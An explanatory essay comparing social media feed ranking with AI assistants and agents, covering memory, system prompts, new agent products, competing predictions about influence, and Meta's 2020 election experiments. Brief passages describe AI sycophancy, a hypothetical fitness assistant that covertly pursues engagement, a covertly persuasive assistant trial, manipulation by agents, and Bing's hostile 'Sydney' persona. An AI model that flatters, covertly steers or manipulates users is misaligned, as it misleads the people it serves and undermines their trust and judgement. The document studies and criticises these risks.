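# How AI assistants that filter information can affect a user's politics, relationships and wellbeing

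## How feeds and assistants decide what a person sees

An AI assistant is a computer system that answers requests in ordinary language and finds, selects or summarises information for the person asking. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known, and Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are similar. The first versions could only use what they had learned in training. Current ones search the web, and some, usually called agents, also act over time on a person's behalf by reading mail, monitoring websites, sending messages and buying things. The more of this work people hand over to an assistant, the more it determines which information they see.

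Social media platforms have held a similar position for well over a decade. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) show each user a feed, a stream of posts that software picks and orders. Most feeds aim to raise engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Researchers have long tested whether feeds make people lonelier, more depressed or more hostile to political opponents. The newer question is whether assistants, by controlling what reaches their users, change politics, relationships and mental health more than feeds do.

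An assistant could have such effects for different reasons. The company running it may instruct it to produce a particular result. Training may leave it with a habit that nobody intended, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Some effects may come from the format alone, as when a four-sentence summary has no room for the smaller party's position. A law against secret instructions would not fix a summary that is too short, so it matters which cause an experiment has isolated.

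### Ranking a feed

Suppose train drivers in a large city are on strike, and a resident opens a social media app for news. The app's ranking algorithm, the software that chooses and orders the posts, first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the resident follows, and others are posts by strangers that people with similar habits have liked. According to *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a 2023 blog post by the company's engineers, Twitter's system selected about 1,500 candidates for each visit from hundreds of millions of posts, and on average half came from accounts the user followed.

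A neural network then predicts engagement. For every candidate it estimates the probability that this particular user will like the post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The algorithm multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

That spring, Twitter published the weights in its ranking formula. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, while a negative reaction, such as blocking the author or asking to see less of them, counted −74. In an example with invented probabilities, a transport reporter posts a list of the trains still running during the strike. The network predicts a 10% chance that the resident will like the post and a 1% chance of a reply, for a score of 0.185. Another person's post calling the drivers greedy has a 4% chance of a like and a 4% chance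 of a reply, so it scores 0.56, about three times as high. Even a 0.5% chance that the resident will block the second author would subtract 0.37 and bring the two posts nearly level.

The algorithm orders the posts by score, breaks up runs of posts by the same author, and adds advertisements. The resident's responses then become training data, so an angry reply to the man who called the drivers greedy makes similar posts score higher the next day. The formula doesn't measure whether the resident now understands the strike. In January 2026, X released the code of a successor, which uses a model derived from Grok to make the predictions but still combines them in a weighted sum.

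This loop is behind the worry about filter bubbles, in which personalisation leaves a person seeing mostly what matches their existing views. The American activist Eli Pariser coined the term and popularised it in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. The loop does not guarantee a filter bubble. People reply to opponents as well as allies, so a feed that favours posts that get replies can just as easily fill up with the other side's most irritating posts.

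### Answering a question

The same resident might instead ask an assistant for the latest on the train strike. What happens next goes roughly like this:

1. The assistant interprets the request. The resident may want to know whether the 8:15 is running, or who is winning the pay dispute, and the system has to settle on a reading.
2. It writes search queries. OpenAI explains in its help pages that ChatGPT may rewrite a prompt before searching, with the help of a rough location, so that a question about good restaurants nearby goes out as "top restaurants San Francisco". For the strike, "train delays today" and "drivers reject pay offer" would bring back different pages.
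3. It chooses pages. A search company returns a ranked list (for workplace accounts, OpenAI names Microsoft's Bing as one recipient of the queries), and the assistant draws on some of the results. News sites that block AI companies' software from reading them may drop out at this point.
4. It summarises. Several thousand words of reporting shrink to perhaps 150.
5. It frames. "Drivers walked out after rejecting a 3% offer" and "Strike strands 200,000 commuters" can both be accurate, and they point the reader at different culprits.
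6. It leaves things out, whether that is the company's profits, last year's broken agreement or the passengers who support the drivers.

The model does the last three steps together as it writes. The way it does them comes from its training, which usually includes learning from people's ratings of its answers. No formula with published weights governs these steps.

Both systems make editorial choices about the strike, but they reveal different parts of them. In the feed, the resident reads each post in its author's own words, under the author's name, and can scroll past the top items to find others, but cannot see the scores or the rejected posts. The assistant shows its finished text and, when it has searched, usually links to some of the pages it used. The resident can compare the answer with those pages, and so can check the assistant's choices more easily than the feed's. However, the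 answer does not show which pages the assistant passed over or which paragraphs it dropped. The assistant also rewrites its sources in its own voice. If it merges a union statement and a company statement into one paragraph, the resident cannot tell whose wording it kept without reading both.

### Memory, hidden instructions and briefings

Personalisation means adapting output to what a system knows or infers about one user. A feed relies mainly on the user's behaviour, while an assistant can also use what the person has told it, sometimes months earlier, through a feature called memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two settings for ChatGPT. One lets it use details that the user has explicitly asked it to keep, and the other lets it draw on past chats in general, so a passing remark about liking Thai food may affect a later answer about lunch.

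Users do not pick most of this material. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" goes through the chat history and selects what looks useful. In OpenAI's own tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and the score for how well answers followed the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%.

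Memory can also affect what an assistant searches for. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search* reported in 2025 that ChatGPT may use stored details about a person when it turns their prompt into a search query. So a resident who once mentioned a job with the rail union and a neighbour who once complained about commuting could type the same question about the strike and get answers from different pages. OpenAI's examples are about restaurants and lunch, and they don't show how often memory alters searches about politics. Personalisation at this stage would be hard for a user to spot, because both neighbours would see normal-looking answers and links.

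OpenAI gives users some ways to check what its assistant remembers about them. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide that restates the company's help pages, describes a summary of memories that users can read and correct, and a list of sources under personalised replies. The guide cautions that the summary may not include everything that memory can use. Even a "temporary" chat can use existing memories unless the user chooses an unpersonalised one before the first message. Removing a remembered fact takes some diligence. According to OpenAI, the fact may be stored in the summary, saved memories, old chats, uploaded files and connected apps, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it.

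The operator also influences what a person sees through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the assistant receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees. Most of it is mundane, such as today's date, how long answers should be, and when to search. An operator could also use it to tell the assistant to prefer certain publishers or to avoid criticising a certain person. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its consumer apps since 2024, but users of most products have to rely on the operator's own account of what the prompts contain.

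In all of this the person at least picks the subject, but in an unprompted briefing the system picks it. OpenAI introduced one such service, ChatGPT Pulse, in 2025. According to VentureBeat, it did most of its research at night and turned it into a personalised daily report. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, compared it to the human assistants that wealthy people have always had. It is also rather like a feed, because the system decides whether the strike is worth the resident's attention this morning, but it writes the item as well.

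### Personal agents in late 2026

Two products have since brought this way of working to many more people. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched an agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots. OpenAI describes Dots as "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*.

Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that a Dot has its own computer and browser in OpenAI's data centres and could connect to more than 4,000 apps at launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index has guides for linking Outlook mail and calendars, Slack, Google Drive and, in the United States, financial accounts. OpenAI tells customers in *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of the launch announcement, that a Dot will learn their preferences and way of thinking as they work together.

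Judging by the examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the messages a Dot sends unasked are mostly about domestic matters, such as a higher internet bill, a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, or clashing shifts at a volunteer event. The journalist Sabrina Ortiz was sceptical because she had rarely found a helpful use for an agent, but she changed her mind after setting up a Dot. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) writes that notifications began to arrive without any further input from her, and that they "honestly amazed" her. Hers is one enthusiastic account, but it is relevant here because she had not asked about any of the things the Dot raised.

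Muse, which people can message in its own app or in WhatsApp, works similarly. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it remembers details mentioned only once and makes unprompted suggestions, such as turning a recipe video someone saved on Instagram into a shopping list. Users choose which apps it can access and whether it can send email or only read it.

Google has tested something comparable, an experimental agent called CC that opened to a limited group in the United States and Canada in December 2025. CC reads Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive and emails a briefing each morning titled "Your Day Ahead".

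Meta and OpenAI have built their controls around actions. Meta's agent, Muse, asks before it sends an email or buys something, and a separate program, Sentinel, can block its access to the internet. Meta's executives told Axios that people who face too many approval requests start granting them by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks through once the user has authorised them (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI restricts unprompted background research to tools that can read but not change anything. These are sensible precautions against a deleted inbox or an unwanted purchase, but they do less about which information the agent shows the user. Meta promises a full record of everything Muse has done and plans to do, but if an agent reads forty emails and mentions three, a user with such a record would still have to think of checking the other thirty-seven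 and then look at them.

The firmest figures on use come from Meta's October 21 earnings call. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent in six weeks, and that a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the same call, says that connecting email or a calendar was also popular. These numbers are large for a new product but small compared with those for the feeds. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) gives 3.64 billion daily users worldwide for Meta's older apps. For each person who used Muse on a given day, roughly 1,400 opened Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp.

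Dots began as a feature for subscribers paying at least $100 a month. On December 2 OpenAI extended it to the $20 plan and to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

### Who pays

The sources of income matter because they shape what a company would gain by tilting the selection. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and an advertising business gains from every extra minute a person spends in the feed. Muse carries no advertising. It is free for most purposes, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and Meta says that it does not share conversations with its advertising systems. (Meta can use people's queries by default, Axios notes, unless they switch this off.)

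Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale. Zuckerberg expects this to bring in more per user than Meta's older apps, which already earn several hundred dollars a year from each American. The fee gives Meta a reason to care which shop Muse finds, but little reason to keep people chatting, particularly as Muse is expensive to run. Osmonbekov points out that delegated shopping gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover and where they spend their money.

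OpenAI charges for Dots by subscription, but ChatGPT as a whole also carries advertising, and OpenAI has a help section for businesses setting up "ChatGPT Ads" campaigns. When it announced its first advertising tests in January 2026, OpenAI promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT writes. The last promise would be by far the hardest for an outsider to check.

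### How many people ask assistants for news

In surveys, far fewer people report using generative AI for news than for other purposes. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* covered six countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. In it, 24% of people said they had used a generative AI tool to get information in the past week, up from 11% a year before. Only 6% had used one to get news, double the previous year's share. The institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covered 48 markets, found that 7% of people used chatbots for news each week, and that 15% of people under 25 did.

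In August 2025, the Pew Research Center asked a slightly different question and found that 9% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75% never did. That year, Pew also found that 53% got news from social media at least sometimes.

All of these figures are more than a year old and predate Muse and Dots, so they probably understate present use. Surveys may also miss news that people get from an assistant without looking for it. Someone who asks whether the trains are running, and learns in passing why the drivers walked out, may not report that as news. Not everyone would count a line in a morning briefing either.

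### Terms for reading the experiments

Surveys of this kind cannot show what assistants or feeds do to people. If heavy users of chatbots are lonelier than others, the chatbots may cause loneliness, or lonely people may turn to chatbots. The stronger studies randomly assign some participants to a treatment, such as a different feed or two weeks without an assistant, while the rest carry on as before. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment or from luck. Preregistration means researchers file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data, which makes it much harder to test twenty outcomes and report only the one that showed an effect.

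Researchers often state effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome to begin with. For example, studies of affective polarisation, the dislike of the opposing party's supporters relative to one's own, often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). If the gap between the two ratings has an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is a shift of 2 points. An intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not people followed it. If researchers ask 1,000 people to quit a platform and only 800 do, the reported effect is an average over all 1,000. The effect on the 800 is a quarter larger, provided that the request didn't affect the other 200. Estimates also come with a margin of error, usually a 95% confidence interval. When that interval includes zero, researchers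 call the result not statistically significant. This doesn't mean that there was no effect, since an interval from −0.2 to +0.3 SD is consistent with a fair amount of harm or benefit.

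## Why an assistant might influence people more than a feed does, and why it might not

Researchers and commentators have made four predictions about assistants. Some expect assistants to influence people far more than feeds do, and others expect hardly any effect. A third group thinks assistants will pull people towards moderate, mainstream views. A fourth expects harm to build up over years as people come to depend on assistants, without anyone manipulating them. Several of these predictions could come true at once, because they are partly about different things.

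### What influence consists of

How much an assistant changes someone's opinion on a subject depends on four factors:

- frequency, or how often the subject comes up in what the assistant shows them
- alteration, or how far the assistant's version differs from what they would have read without it (leaving something out counts)
- acceptance, or how much of that version they believe
- persistence, or how long the effect lasts

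A source's influence is roughly the number of times someone sees it, multiplied by the slant each time, the share of that slant the person accepts, and the share of the shift that lasts. An example with invented numbers is the resident who wants to know about the train strike, whose sympathy for the drivers is measured from 0 to 100. The resident asks an assistant about the strike once, and the slant in its answer would move a completely trusting reader by 10 points. The resident accepts 30% of it, a shift of 3 points, and a third of that survives the month, leaving 1 point. Over the same week, a feed shows the resident 20 posts about the strike, each of which would move a trusting reader by 2 points. The resident is warier of social media and accepts only 5%, so the posts add up to 2 points, of which about 0.7 survives. With 60 posts, about 2 points would survive, twice the assistant's effect.

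This breakdown simplifies how influence works. The twentieth post about a strike probably influences a reader less than the first, and the factors affect one another, since people are more likely to notice and disbelieve a heavily slanted answer. But the breakdown helps show where people disagree. If one person thinks assistants matter because people trust them, and another thinks they don't because people rarely ask them about politics, they may both be right about the factor they have in mind.

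### More influence than a feed

The fullest case for strong influence is in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length analysis by more than fifty researchers, most of them at Google. It predates today's personal agents and describes a future in which one assistant becomes a person's main way of using the internet. People would ask it for the headlines most relevant to them instead of visiting news sites. If someone wanted to understand string theory, the assistant would write a new explanation to suit what they already knew, so they would no longer look for an existing one. Developers have good reason to build such an assistant, since one with access to more of a person's life can give more useful answers.

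A feed controls what people see on one platform. Someone who reads a misleading post on X may still get a better account from a newspaper or a friend's email. If one assistant summarises the posts, the newspaper and the email, its mistakes and omissions can affect all three, so one source is less likely to correct another.

Gabriel and colleagues also give reasons to expect that users will readily accept what an assistant tells them. People tend to believe those who seem trustworthy and knowledgeable, and an assistant that can write fluently on any subject may seem to know more than it does. Users may come to regard it as a neutral part of the background. Personalised answers are often more useful, which builds trust further. An assistant can also mislead while being open about some of its aims. Their example is a fitness assistant that truthfully tells users it is looking after their health,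 while it also tries to keep them using the app. A user who checked each piece of its advice might find nothing wrong.

Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI and its social effects, puts more weight on intimacy. In *AI Agents Will Be Manipulation Engines* (2024), she predicted that companies would sell agents as the equivalent of an unpaid personal assistant that knows its user's schedule, friends and habits. She thinks people feel comfortable with such an agent because of an illusion that it is humanlike and on their side. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have similarly warned that assistants could make manipulation possible on an industrial scale by combining intimate data from conversations with the ability to say what people want to hear.

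*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that if the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce also run people's agents, they will probably increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. It calls instead for "agent advocates" that users control. The paper's claim is narrower than Crawford's, and it suggests that an agent the user controls should steer them less than a company's agent with the same memory and access to email.

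Hannah Rose Kirk, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, and three colleagues examined what personalisation adds. An ordinary language model chooses each word using a probability that depends on the words so far:

p(next word | previous words)

In a personalised model, as Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) define it in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, the probability also depends on who is asking:

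p(next word | previous words, user)

The extra term can be very helpful. An earlier system called WebGPT gave an answer centred on Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like, and a personalised model might do better for a user in Lagos or Jakarta. But the same term allows the model to learn which opinions its user likes to hear. Kirk and colleagues worry that sycophancy would then reinforce the user's biases, and that society would become more polarised if this happened to enough people. They also point out that the risks are hard to separate from the benefits, because people may come to depend too much on a particularly useful assistant. Their taxonomy includes no estimate of how likely these outcomes are.

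These writers all rely mainly on acceptance, the idea that users readily believe what an assistant tells them. They add that people would use an assistant often, because one system would handle everything, and that it could alter information in ways users can't easily see. Researchers could test the prediction that an assistant influences people more than a feed does by assigning some people to get their news through an assistant and others through a feed, with the same slant in both. The prediction would look wrong if, after several months, the assistant group's views had moved no further than the feed group's. It would also be weaker if users turned out to doubt an assistant as readily as they doubt a stranger's post.

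### Little influence on politics

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, thinks the fear of persuasive AI repeats an earlier mistake. After the American election and the Brexit referendum of 2016, many people believed that the data company Cambridge Analytica had swung votes with messages tailored to individuals. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon notes that later research largely debunked such claims.

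Simon accepts that chatbots can change people's minds in experiments, but the experimenters paid participants to talk to the chatbots. Outside experiments, a persuasive message has to reach people who have plenty of other things to look at, tend to distrust political messages, and hold political views that are hard to change. People also find reasons to discount information they disagree with, and avoid it when they can. They do this with politicians and newspapers they dislike, and Simon expects them to do it with AI too. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and the media will erode trust in institutions, whether or not it persuades anyone.

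These points are convincing for campaigns, which have a message and need an audience, but less so for an assistant that selects information. When the resident asks why the trains have stopped, the assistant already has the resident's attention. People can also discount a union leader's speech because they know who is speaking, but they have no similar cue to discount an assistant's summary of the dispute.

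*Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, includes an example of how easily a selection error can pass unnoticed. The paper summarises a 2025 symposium at Balliol College, Oxford. One speaker there had asked an AI model about bringing cured ham and chorizo home from Spain, and it confidently answered that this was allowed. The speaker discovered only by looking at the underlying search results that temporary restrictions applied and that the answer relied on out-of-date sources. A less careful traveller would have relied on the wrong answer, even though no one was trying to persuade them of anything.

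There are reasons to expect small effects besides those Simon gives. Users of an assistant mostly choose the subject, whereas a feed can show them an angry post about immigration when they came to see photographs of a cousin's baby. Most requests also have little to do with politics, judging by how popular shopping is on Muse and how few people use AI for news. If politics rarely comes up, even a biased assistant that users trust has few chances to influence their political views. However, users don't choose the subjects of unprompted briefings, so this argument gets weaker as people adopt them.

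Competition might also help. A company whose assistant openly favoured one party would annoy roughly half its customers, who could go elsewhere. This protects people from bias they can detect, but much less from omissions they don't notice, such as a missing paragraph. A customer whose assistant has two years of memories and a connection to their bank also has more to lose by switching.

The case for small effects relies on influence being infrequent, seldom accepted and short-lived. A long experiment with ordinary, unpaid users would weaken that case if it found that their assistants' selection of news noticeably shifted their political views and that the shift remained months later. Researchers have already run an eight-week trial of a covertly persuasive assistant, but covert argument is only one way an assistant could influence someone.

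### A pull towards the mainstream

The third group agrees that assistants will have influence and expects most of it to be good. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews divides communication technologies into those that make people's views of the world diverge and those that make them converge. He gives the printing press as a classic example of divergence. It let Lutherans spread their ideas far more widely than earlier heretics had, and it let scholars compare texts and notice contradictions between them. He says social media has a similar effect because each person gets a different selection of content.

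By contrast, American television news in the middle of the twentieth century had only three networks, and in the mid-1960s 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were showing one of their newscasts. With so few competitors, no network had much to gain from being different. Matthews thinks language models resemble the networks, because developers train them in much the same way on very similar text, and the models behave much the same for everyone until someone gives them context.

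Matthews's main example comes from X. In January 2026 a federal immigration agent, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. When people on X argued about the video, some asked Grok, Elon Musk's assistant, whether Good had been trying to run Ross over. Grok answered that she had not, which many of the conservatives in the thread did not welcome. Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini give similar answers. He takes this as a sign that the owner's politics do not easily get into the model, though Musk's company can change Grok's instructions at any time.

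The philosopher Dan Williams has built on this argument. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes him as arguing that social media shifted power from experts and gatekeepers to the masses, and that language models are "a technocratising force" that shifts it back. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times makes a similar historical case. The opening of his March 2026 column, reproduced in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, groups TikTok with the printing press and contrasts them with radio and television, which have high barriers to entry. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch also reports his test of the leading chatbots, whose method UnHerd (2026) called "at best, questionable".

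Companies that make assistants have a commercial reason to make them accurate. A feed can make money from a false post if people reply to it, but people use an assistant to get things done, and they will stop using one that keeps giving them the wrong train times. On most subjects, accurate answers come from mainstream sources, so the same incentive favours those sources. I expect it to work better for timetables than for politics, as the strike illustrates.

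Passengers soon find out whether the 8:15 was running, but they don't find out in the same way whether the company or the union was more to blame. An assistant can therefore please its users on the second question without being right.

William Brady and Eli Finkel, who have studied polarisation for years, reject the prediction altogether in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, though they call it "seductive" and say they would like it to be true. The obvious difficulty is personalisation. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* imagines a college football fan who relies on articles generated for that fan alone and ends up with a picture of the sport that doesn't match any other fan's. Several participants in the Balliol symposium had a related concern. A newspaper's readers may live in a bubble, but they all see roughly the same front page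 and can talk about it with one another.

Matthews admits that sycophancy gives him pause. He suspects that it leads to delusion only in a minority of users, after they have given the model a lot of context, and he thinks that very few people customise their assistants enough to make them diverge. That assumption was reasonable when people typed questions into an empty chat window, but it is less safe now that memory and connected email accounts supply the context automatically.

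But if the prediction is right and assistants do converge, millions of people would share a handful of editors. Matthews raises this problem himself, noting that the television networks converged on a limited and slanted consensus. They relied heavily on official sources and treated views outside a narrow range as suspect. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later Smith could have said the same things without trouble.

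If the leading assistants are trained on similar text, they may make the same mistake, and a careful user who compares three of them will find that they agree. Gabriel and colleagues list this uniformity as a risk, along with the opposite risk that personalisation will entrench people's existing views. Both could happen at once if assistants gave everyone the same facts but interpreted them to suit each user. A shared slant would also be harder to criticise than a television network's was, because anyone could watch the CBS evening news, while an assistant's answers are private and worded differently for each person.

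This prediction is mostly about the direction of alteration. It also requires a fair amount of acceptance, since an assistant that nobody believes cannot moderate anyone's views. The prediction would be wrong if two politically opposed neighbours who had each used an assistant for a year got conflicting answers to the same factual question, or if regular users' beliefs about basic facts drifted further apart. Evidence that chatbots give moderate answers would support only half of the prediction, because people might read those answers and keep their old opinions.

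### Slow dependence

The last prediction does not depend on assistants giving slanted answers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small, sensible decisions to hand tasks to AI, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. In their account, these institutions serve people tolerably well today partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because they have always needed human work and thought and so could not neglect people entirely. As AI replaces that work and thought, institutions have less need to serve people, and voting and consumer choice may also become less effective.

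Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has always depended on people to hold ideas and pass them on. An idea could spread while harming its believers, but one that ruined them tended to disappear with them. That limit loosens once AI systems can write, select and pass on ideas themselves, and ideas may then spread partly because AI can easily reproduce them. The researchers see an early and mostly harmless example in "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from Meta.

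People have good reasons to go along with the change. An assistant is cheap and offers more patience and attention than most people can get from their friends. As more of public life passes through assistants, doing without one becomes harder, much as it is now difficult to deal with a court without a lawyer. The paper describes a future in which people rely on AI for news, analysis and entertainment, and calls this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself". The concern is that people would be much less able to change course if it went badly. The argument extends to a possible existential catastrophe, but someone could accept the claims about news without accepting that.

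Gabriel and colleagues suggest that small changes in behaviour may add up to a different life from the one a person would have chosen, and that people who always have an assistant available may lose the habit of working things out for themselves. After a few years, the resident who lets an assistant follow the strike may no longer know which local reporter is worth reading.

This influence would be hard to detect by asking people whether they are satisfied. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) points out that developers usually treat a person's goals as fixed before the conversation starts, although the conversation can change them. If an assistant gradually gives someone a taste for short, reassuring summaries, that person will sincerely rate them highly, partly because of the assistant's influence.

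Each answer from an assistant may change very little, but the effects could add up if people keep asking often and gradually lose the alternatives. The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption has held up well so far, but continued progress does not by itself show that people will lose control.

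The prediction is hard to test because the two groups in a randomised trial live in the same society. If assistants weaken local newspapers, the newspapers get worse for the control group too, so comparing the two groups won't reveal that damage. The prediction about individuals is easier to test. The worry about personal dependence would be much weaker if people who had relied on assistants for several years could go back to finding and judging news on their own about as well as similar people who had never used one, and still had friends to ask.

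## Experiments that switched social media ranking on and off

Comparing the influence of assistants with that of social media feeds requires knowing how much feeds influence people. The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the ranking for randomly chosen users and left everyone else's unchanged. Only the platforms could run most of these experiments, so much of the evidence comes from companies with a stake in the result.

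### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook experimented on the feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether the emotions in their friends' posts would affect their own (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. One group saw fewer positive posts because the software omitted each one with a probability of 10% to 90%, depending on the user. Another group saw fewer negative posts. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

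People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and very slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to matter much to any one person or for a smaller experiment to detect.

The researchers counted words and did not ask people how they felt, so it is also unclear whether anyone's mood changed. They argue that users weren't just copying their friends' language, because hiding negative posts also led people to write more positive words. That isn't conclusive, since a feed with fewer negative posts probably has a larger share of positive posts to copy.

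The experiment is better known for including Facebook users without their knowledge. For consent, the company relied on the data policy that everyone accepts when opening an account. Inder Verma, the editor of the journal that published the results, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

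For the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) worked with outside academics on a more careful set of experiments, and this time the participants agreed to take part. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor the findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who evaluated the collaboration, thought Meta set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence, though he also called the studies rigorous and transparent (quoted in Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

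*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports on a three-month experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithm. Those with the chronological feed spent 21% less time on Facebook, according to *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023). Their Facebook feeds contained over two-thirds more material from untrustworthy sources, but only a little over half as much uncivil material.

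These are large changes, but Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, how far apart people were on the issues, or other key attitudes. Eckles, who used to work at Facebook, points to one small exception in the unweighted results. The chronological group's knowledge of the news fell by 0.035 SD, perhaps because people pick up some news by accident and this group was spending less time where that happens.

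*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another of the experiments, which tested the filter bubble directly on 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months. For half of them, the algorithm ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Such sources made up 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw. The treatment group did not spend noticeably less time on Facebook, and they were more likely than the control group to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

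After the election the researchers compared the two groups on eight measures, including affective polarisation, positions on issues and belief in false claims. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. They also looked for effects in particular kinds of people, such as those with extreme views or little political knowledge, and found none in 272 comparisons.

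One likely reason is that Facebook users see little political content there. The typical treated user saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, but only about 7% of what the median American user saw was political. At that rate, the experiment removed three or four political posts a day from the feeds of people who were also hearing about the presidential campaign from television and their families.

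The newest result from the project has the same weakness. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, 2026) reports that cutting exposure by about 70% to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation had no measurable effect on attitudes. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, notes in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that this meant removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The study also counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice. Posts that the fact-checkers missed stayed in the feed, and they may matter more. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of flagged ones.

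Three months is also short compared with the years people spend on these platforms. *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, by a researcher at the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that works on platform safety, compares the effects found in Meta's ranking experiments with the national trend. The experiments changed affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations (SD) after about six weeks, while the nationwide rise has been 1.1 SD. If a feed added 0.03 SD every six weeks and none of it wore off, it would produce the whole rise in under five years. Experiments of this length can't rule out that effects accumulate in this way, but nobody has shown that they do, and the researcher has other reasons to doubt that social media is a major cause.

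### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

More than a year after the first papers appeared, another group of researchers pointed out that Facebook's algorithm had changed in the middle of the chronological feed experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit claims of voter fraud and other content from untrustworthy sources. Participants who kept the algorithmic feed therefore had a modified version of it for much of the study, and Guess and colleagues had not reported this.

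Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used separate Facebook data on views of news articles to estimate the effect of the emergency measures. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% after election day and stayed low until March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have cut it by only about 22% relative to the chronological feed. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the measures covered only roughly the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week study.

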